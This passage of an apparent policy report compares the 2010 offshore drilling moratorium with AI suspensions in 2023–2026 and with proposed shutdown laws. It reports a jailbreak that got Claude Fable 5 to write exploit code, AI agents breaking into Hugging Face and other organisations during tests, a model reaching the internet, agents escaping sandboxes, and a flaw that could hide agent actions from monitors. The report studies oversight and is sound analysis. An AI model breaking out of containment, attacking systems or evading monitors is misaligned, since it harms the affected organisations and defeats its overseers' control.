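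The loss of staff may matter more than the new structure. The two bureaus had 1,500 full-time employees under Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, according to a news report reposted by Saving Seafood (2026). They still carried out more than 12,000 inspections a year, but the new agency will also have to oversee seabed mining and more oil leases. In August, its acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*), which had cemented BP's well in 2010.

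Meanwhile, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 requires Interior to hold 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades, according to Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. At the first sale, on 10 December 2025, 30 companies offered $279 million in winning bids for 181 tracts, the U.S. Department of the Interior announced. In May 2010, Salazar could cancel a Gulf sale on his own authority, but a Secretary now has much less freedom to cancel one that Congress has required.

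### How long each restriction lasted

| Measure | Duration | Who sought to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | 135 days in 2010 | Suppliers, Gulf politicians, trade groups |
| Wait for the first deepwater permit | 139 days, to 28 February 2011 | Ensco, the Back to Work Coalition, House Republicans |
| Well control rule, 2016 version | About three years | Trump administration, with industry support |
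| Well control rule, 2019 version | About four years | Environmental groups, Biden administration |
| Well control rule, 2023 version | Since October 2023; changes proposed in 2026 | Trump administration |
| Separate leasing and safety bureaus | About 15 years, to July 2026 | Trump administration, with industry support |
| Safety management rule | Since 2010 | BSEE, to update it |

The companies that had the most to lose from the moratorium were much less prominent in the later disputes over the rules. Supply-boat owners need working rigs, but they have little reason to care whether an oil company investigates a faulty valve within 90 days or 120. Oil companies and their trade associations do care, and they could wait for a sympathetic president because the rules made drilling more expensive without stopping it.

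## How have suspensions of AI systems begun and ended so far?

The best-documented AI suspensions that had ended by December 2026 all lasted less than two months, compared with 135 days for the drilling moratorium. Governments ordered two of these suspensions, and the companies that make the systems ordered the rest, usually because one of their models had misbehaved.

A company trains an AI model on large computers for weeks or months, tests it, often uses it internally, and then releases it to customers. A suspension can stop any of these steps. Italy and the United States cut off models that customers were already using, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, mostly stopped their own training and testing. Texas also paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026 out of concern for the electricity grid, but this did not stop any AI system.

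### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check whether its users were children. It acted under the European Union's data protection law, which lets a national authority temporarily limit the processing of data. In response, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy.

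In April, the Garante published a list of changes OpenAI had to make, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask users their age. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after about four weeks. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, had called the order disproportionate, but there is little sign that the Garante gave way to him, since OpenAI made changes the Garante had asked for. The investigation continued after the block ended, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The company said it would appeal.

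### Who switched off Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later because of an order from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable shared its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable, the public version, had safeguards against such uses, most importantly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests.

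Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way round these safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about the jailbreak, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Amazon was both Anthropic's largest investor and a competitor. It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

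At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get the government's permission before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and included foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone worldwide. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

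The same source said Anthropic had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, gave a different account, writing that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The report supports Sacks's claim that Amodei refused, but it does not show how much officials had told Amodei about the danger.

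Anthropic objected to the order on the day it arrived. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

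This argument depends partly on the safety margin Anthropic had built into the classifiers, which made them block many requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak that unlocked only those requests would do little damage, and Anthropic considered Amazon's discovery to be of this kind. It distinguished such cases from a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Nobody had yet found one for Fable.

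The government still had a reasonable case for acting before it studied the details. A credible tester had reported a gap in the safeguards around a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and officials could not have known at once how far the gap extended. But this justifies a short stop better than it justifies an unexplained order. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

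### The legal basis for the order

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act, the department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had regularly used these "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

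According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence use by parties from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It was an odd choice for an order that covered foreigners of every nationality, and Commerce did not say in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a section of the 2018 Act on "interim controls" for emerging technology essential to national security, which seems to fit the case better. The essay suggests that Anthropic might still have escaped the controls through an exception for widely distributed software.

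Other lawyers were also cautious. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of laws on the transfer of sensitive technology, because it applied them to people who merely used a model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

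*The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of numbered parts that inspectors can trace. The shutdown supports this argument, since an order directed at foreigners also cut off every American customer. This happened because an online service has nothing like a border post where someone checks passports.

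### Why Commerce lifted the controls

Commerce eased the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable's users got it back the next day:

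12 June to 30 June = 18 days

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the key to ending the controls was easing White House concerns about people getting round the safeguards. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had pledged to deal with the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

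Commerce may have ended the suspension because Anthropic had met a condition by adding the new classifier, but Anthropic's own tests make this less clear. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the older and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, blocking the technique in Fable did little to protect anyone, since an attacker could use a different model. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government had reason to want the gap closed even if this use of it was harmless.

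The government gained more from Anthropic's promises about future models. The company agreed to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend technical staff to the government's testers, and provide computing power for joint research. It said some of this continued existing work.

Critics of the order had argued that it helped China. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) mentions complaints that the shutdown gave Chinese developers valuable time, and IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports similar warnings from venture capitalists and technology executives. When Lutnick announced that he had lifted the controls, he said he wanted to strengthen "America's leadership in AI", so he clearly had competition in mind, though that doesn't show that the critics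 changed his decision.

Anthropic was under pressure to settle too. It had announced on 1 June that it had filed to go public, and Bove points out that investors might worry about a government that could switch off its models at will. Tom Brown, a co-founder, reportedly took over the negotiations from Amodei. The new classifier and the promises are enough to explain why Commerce ended the controls, but it isn't clear from public accounts how much either side conceded because of the commercial damage.

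The order also affected OpenAI, although Commerce had not sent it to that company. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners approved by the administration, but it said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would at least have given officials and the company the same criteria to argue about, though it would not have stopped Commerce from acting.

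### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools) broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing several kinds of work for different lengths of time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these pauses.

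OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The pause lasted two weeks for its latest models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer.

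In early August, tests of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help.

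OpenAI's policy required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. OpenAI was therefore following its own rules rather than a government order. It could change those rules, and was already planning to revise them in August.

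OpenAI set new security requirements for the work it had paused. It had to run programs written by its models in stricter isolation, cut riskier work off from the internet, and monitor more of what the models did. Before the break-in, it had focused its monitoring on the uses it thought most dangerous and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

Under the new system, automated monitors examine a model's reasoning and actions and should alert staff to suspicious activity within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered, and said that the security work as a whole had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

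On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, says the new requirements were in place but the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The suspension therefore had no single end date. OpenAI did not give the exact dates of the two-week pause in either post, or say whether it had chosen two weeks in advance. It is therefore unclear whether this part of the suspension ended because a fixed term ran out or because OpenAI met a condition by finishing the work.

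OpenAI also published test results to support its decision to release Astra. In one test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is useful evidence that Astra was better behaved, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and one model's good behaviour is little evidence that the research clusters where OpenAI trains other models are secure.

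### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after the large training run resumed, OpenAI stopped again. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, but it paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September.

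During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access.

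This was a better test than waiting for a set number of days, because OpenAI tried to defeat its own protections and published some of the ways it succeeded. The results also suggest that the August security work left serious gaps. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, when it thought its requirements were strict enough, and its own agents got out in September.

OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they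 had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI resumed training about three weeks before it announced this on 23 October, so the announcement gave outsiders no chance to question the decision beforehand. A government that lifts a suspension usually has to tell the people it restricted, but a company that restricts only itself does not.

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. KTVU's timeline, published at the end of November, does not mention a release, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has postponed or abandoned the model.

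### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also had trouble with its own tests that summer. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Anthropic reported in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's next suspension, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and was not responding to a specific incident or concern.

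The delay moved the start of the main training from November to January 2027. Anthropic planned to use the time to transfer technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computers that would better protect the finished model from theft. *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, adds that Anthropic could extend the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

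The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The training delay has a minimum length, but the reports give none for the release pause, only a general aim that safety and security should keep up with development. A company could say at almost any time that it had or had not met that aim.

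Anthropic also announced a trial 14-day wait before it would use a newly trained model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei suggested that a future law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. It would apply to every new frontier model, so the requirement could remain in place after the training delay ends.

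Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thought developers could build it safely. He instead asked for laws that would block models above certain capability levels unless their safety had improved to match. His own delay is a modest version of this idea, since it slows one stage of one company's work.

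Amodei called the delays in releasing models "costly", but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much damage, though the company had been on the stock market for only 11 days and its share price could have moved for other reasons. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from AI safety campaigners and researchers, once its closest allies. Amodei may have hoped to answer them, but he presented the delay as the company's own precaution.

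### Conditions, terms and pressure

Italy's order is the clearest case of a suspension that ended because a company met a condition. The Garante published its demands, set a deadline, and could judge the result. OpenAI's September pause also ended after the company fixed known faults, but OpenAI chose the tests and decided when it had passed them. The same is true of the large training run it restarted in August.

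No government suspension ended because a fixed term ran out. OpenAI's two-week pause may have ended that way, and Anthropic's six-week delay might too, if Amodei does not extend it. A company can easily announce a short term, but outsiders cannot tell from the end date whether the work was finished.

None of these suspensions clearly ended because of outside pressure. Fable 5's comes closest, since customers lost a product they were already using and critics warned about China. But most of what is known about the negotiations comes from Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and both had reason to describe the ending as an agreement about safety.

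UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that California state officials have proposed letting the state order a halt to dangerous models, a power it does not yet have. Under the proposal, officials would have to withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed.

| Suspension | Ordered by | Trigger | Stated condition for ending | Length | How it ended | What remained |
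|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Garante, under EU data protection law | Data leak; use of personal data; no age checks | Published list of changes | About four weeks | OpenAI made changes | Investigation; €15 million fine in 2024, which OpenAI contested |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department, under export controls | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | None made public | 18 days; some Mythos users back after 14 | New classifier and pledges; effect of outside pressure unknown | Stricter blocking; earlier government access to new models |
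| OpenAI training, July to August 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | New security and monitoring requirements | Two weeks for some training; largest run until 28 August | OpenAI judged the large run's requirements met; unclear for the two-week pause | More monitoring and isolation; some small runs still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic tests and training environments, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Problems in its own cybersecurity tests | Unclear | Several weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
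| OpenAI training, September 2026 | OpenAI | Research model reached the internet | Stronger safeguards | 11 days | OpenAI fixed the faults its agents had found | No internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra release | OpenAI | Researchers' safety concerns | Unclear | Since 28 September 2026 | No release reported by the end of November | Unclear |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | No specific incident | At least six weeks, with an option to extend | Until January 2027 or later | Still in force in early December 2026 | 14-day wait before using new models in research |

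## Would a government suspension of AI meet the same resistance?

The AI suspensions of 2023 to 2026 each stopped one company's work. An AI equivalent of the drilling moratorium would stop a whole class of systems because one developer caused an accident. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's controls and disables hospital computers in several states, and a federal agency then orders every company with similarly capable models to stop for six months.

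The resistance would depend on what the companies had to stop. The Interior Department let finished wells keep producing, so the closest equivalent is a halt on training or releasing new frontier models (the most capable ones) that leaves existing models running. Customers would notice little at first. A recall would also withdraw the models customers already use and hurt them the same day, as the Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026.

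### The powers that exist

OCSLA's suspension clause, section 1334 of title 43 of the U.S. Code, was written to let Interior stop drilling on a threat of serious harm. Interior normally had to extend the affected leases by the time lost. To cancel a lease because of such a threat, it first had to suspend operations for five years and then compensate the company, according to a summary by the Environmental Law Reporter (2011). In a 1970s ruling printed by the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), an appeals court read the suspension power broadly, holding that the Secretary could suspend existing leases whenever he found that the risk to the sea outweighed the immediate national interest in drilling.

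Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI. The closest thing is the export-control law that Commerce used against Fable 5, but it would not authorize a halt to training. It controls what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so a developer with American staff and computers could keep training.

Even a recall stretches the export-control law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that serving a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" controlled technology to that person. Someone who sends a prompt gets back an answer, not the model's source code or weights, the numbers that make the model work. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. But under its rules, giving a foreigner a finished program isn't this kind of export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the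 source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing law was enough.

In court, however, export controls give the government an advantage that Interior did not have. Feldman blocked the May directive under the Administrative Procedure Act because Interior had explained it badly. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from that kind of review and from the requirement to seek public comment. Moloney (2025) similarly writes that courts have only a limited role in reviewing Commerce's blacklist of foreign companies. A company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it probably could not defeat the order just by showing that Commerce had explained it poorly.

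The Trump administration's other arrangements are voluntary. In June it created a 30-day review of new models that gives officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). But Conner noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

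An unpublished review could delay models much as slow permitting delayed wells after October 2010, and it would be harder to challenge. Ensco could ask Judge Feldman to set a deadline because Interior required permits, so it had to answer applications. A developer that holds back a model at an official's request has no application that a judge could order the government to answer.

The European Union has a clearer power. The European Commission's *Article 93*, part of the EU's AI Act, allows the Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. Companies also have procedural rights borrowed from EU product law, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. The European Commission's *Article 83* also allows national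 authorities to withdraw "high-risk" AI systems whose providers fail to correct formal faults such as missing documentation.

Article 93 covers the supply of models in Europe. The Commission could use it to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but not to stop an American company from training the next one. To restrict a whole class of models, it would have to approach each provider separately and justify each request.

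### The powers that politicians have proposed

By early December 2026, American lawmakers had proposed several measures for stopping AI models but had enacted none of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

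The bill might not have covered that break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to outsiders and to incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

Three other House members published a plan for a SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic has sent Congress its own draft, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative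 Greg Casar want a general pause, which Landes describes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control of Congress*.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Would it reach uninvolved developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | After a reported incident; only for systems that cost over $100 million to train, with a revenue test for those sold to others | Unclear |
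| SAFE AI Act | Unclear from the outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Only if their models were dangerous |
| Senate draft | Federal government | If it judged a model unsafe | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Only if their models posed that risk |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, by passing the bill | Training uses more than 10^25 calculations and no federal review system exists yet | Yes |
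| California proposal | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model | Only if their models posed the threat |

The Sanders–Casar bill most resembles the moratorium because it would set its scope by the size of the system, as Interior set the moratorium's scope by depth and then by equipment. Most of the other proposals are closer to the rig-by-rig decisions Feldman wanted from Interior. Anthropic's draft would rule out the hypothetical order because it would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model and require Commerce to persuade a judge.

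### Could an agency justify stopping the other developers?

If Congress passed an AI version of OCSLA's suspension clause, with ordinary court review, the agency would need to show that the developers shared a fault. Interior could point to the blowout preventer, which drillers bought from the same few suppliers. AI developers have no such common part, but they use similar training methods and safeguards. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the congressman cites the incidents at both companies as grounds for a shutdown power.

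These incidents are stronger evidence of a shared problem than Interior's shear-ram tests because they were real intrusions. But if a badly configured test caused them, other developers could check their own settings within days. The agency would then have to explain why a company that had checked its settings must still wait six months. Interior failed to give a comparable explanation for its moratorium in May 2010.

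Interior's best argument for a general halt to deepwater drilling was that a second blowout would overwhelm the response to the first. An agency regulating AI could make a similar argument if the specialists who repair hacked computers were all busy restoring hospital systems. It would need figures to show this, as Salazar had for skimming boats in July, and the argument would no longer apply once the hospitals were working again. This might justify a halt of several weeks, but a six-month halt would need another reason.

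Most of the evidence for an AI suspension would have to come from the industry. Interior relied on outside engineers in 2010, while Commerce had competing accounts of Fable 5 from Amazon and Anthropic, both interested companies. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence*. That would give an agency evidence that no interested company had selected. Without it, the companies under suspension would control much of the evidence a judge needed.

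### Who would sue, and over what harm?

The first lawsuit might well come from a dependent business rather than a developer. Hornbeck sued ten days after the May directive. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued 11 days after Commerce's order against Fable 5. Its product ran on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it had asked for.

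Like the large oil companies, which left the court fight to their suppliers, Anthropic did not join the suit. It said it was "grateful to the administration" for working with it. But developers aren't always so cautious, and Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In a training halt, data-centre builders and chip sellers would be in a position closer to Hornbeck's, because they would lose orders while developers kept earning money from existing models.

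Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained". This is a good argument against an order that stops one company's models, because customers of its rivals can keep working. It is weaker against a training halt that stops every leading American developer at once. Such a halt would be harder to justify, but each developer would lose ground only to foreign companies and to those too small for the order to cover. The best claim of irreparable harm would come from a small firm that could show it would run out of money before the halt ended.

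### How could the order end?

The July directive left the decision to end the moratorium almost entirely to Salazar's judgement. The current AI proposals have a similar weakness. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence officials would need. California officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News. Developers could ask a court to block the order, but it would stay in force in the meantime. It is harder to tell when a model has stopped being dangerous than it was to see when BP's well had stopped leaking.

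The EU's procedure is a better template for ending a suspension early. Before the Commission asks a provider to withdraw a model, its AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider commits to measures that address the risk, the Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter (EU AI Act's *Article 93*). An American agency could set one end date for the suspension and let each developer out earlier if it makes similar commitments.

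The terms could include a test that recreates the accident, but the agency would have to decide how many clean results to demand. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model that misbehaves 1% of the time:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

After 300 clean tests, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%. But an agent that failed 1% of the time would still fail 10,000 times in a million tasks. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 clean tests, and even these would mean little if the model behaved differently in real use. An agency that demanded near-certainty might never let anyone resume, so it would have to state how much risk it accepted, a figure Salazar never gave for drilling.

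### When do accidents mobilise an industry's defenders?

Political scientists call an accident like the hospital failure a focusing event. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, describes such events as sudden, rare and harmful, and says they can open a "window of opportunity" for new policy. The idea goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political moment come together.

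Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*. He classified witnesses at congressional hearings by affiliation and tone, according to a summary by Farr, a student. Most of the events changed which issues dominated the debate. Interest groups then tried to expand or contain the issue, and those already in power had to play down the event or defend existing policy.

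Birkland's *After Disaster* covers four kinds of disaster, including oil spills. The best-known American spill before 2010 came from the tanker Exxon Valdez, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. After the much larger spill of 2010, Congress passed no comparable law on drilling safety, and the new rules came from the Interior Department.

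The moratorium's opponents are a good example of containment. They blamed BP alone for the spill, which was on television every day, rather than denying it. Birkland's account explains why they would do this, but not why they organised so quickly. They probably did so because the moratorium cost them money within days, whereas most safety laws impose their costs over years. If so, AI's defenders would mobilise much faster against a recall than against a training halt.

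Efforts to contain the issue have already begun in the debate over AI. Anthropic described the Fable jailbreak as narrow. An opinion article in CyberScoop accepts that lawmakers have reason to worry about agents that hack other companies but argues that a shutdown power won't fix the problem. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further in its headline. Lieu, by contrast, uses the incidents to expand the issue from two companies' tests to national security.

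Rozenshtein instead concludes from the Fable order that Congress should set standards before the next emergency. He objects that the order had no standards and rested on disputed facts, which is similar to Feldman's complaint about the May directive, but neither he nor the Harvard essay uses the drilling moratorium as a precedent.

AI accidents may also hold public attention for less time than the BP spill, which lasted almost three months. According to Baker Botts, none of the recently disclosed AI incidents caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Even a serious attack on hospitals could be over within a week, leaving supporters of a six-month halt to defend it after the disaster had ended.

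### Where the comparison breaks down

Oil companies drill on public land under leases and permits, so Interior could return the lost time by extending leases and could still withhold permits after the moratorium ended. AI developers, however, train models on computers they own or rent. An agency could not give back six months of a lost technological lead, and once its order expired, it would have no permits to withhold unless Congress had also created a licensing system.

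Geography would help the agency, because the costs of a training halt would be more spread out than the moratorium's. Those fell on a few Louisiana parishes, whose politicians of both parties fought the moratorium together. AI users live everywhere, and most would lose too little from a halt to organise. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, probably has the most to lose of any state, but its government is asking for the power to shut models down. Communities near data centres may not defend the industry either. Landes reports that voters approved restrictions in about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. They were mainly worried about electricity bills and noise, though, so the results don't show support for stopping AI research.

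Software is harder to confine than a drilling rig. Few rigs left the Gulf during the moratorium, and any that did took the risk of a blowout with them, but a model running abroad can still attack an American hospital. If a developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California concedes in its own report that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. Training is harder to move because it needs very large data centres, which companies can't build elsewhere in six months. But foreign developers who already have them could carry on. Because six months is a long time in AI, the warning about China is more serious than the Gulf politicians' warning about OPEC.

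Some AI developers, including Anthropic, also want a slower pace. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, and the company's draft bill sets a high bar for stopping even one model. If an agency stopped all the leading developers, Anthropic would probably argue for a narrower order, and it might be more persuasive than the oil companies were in 2010 because it had already accepted some limits.

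### How long would it last?

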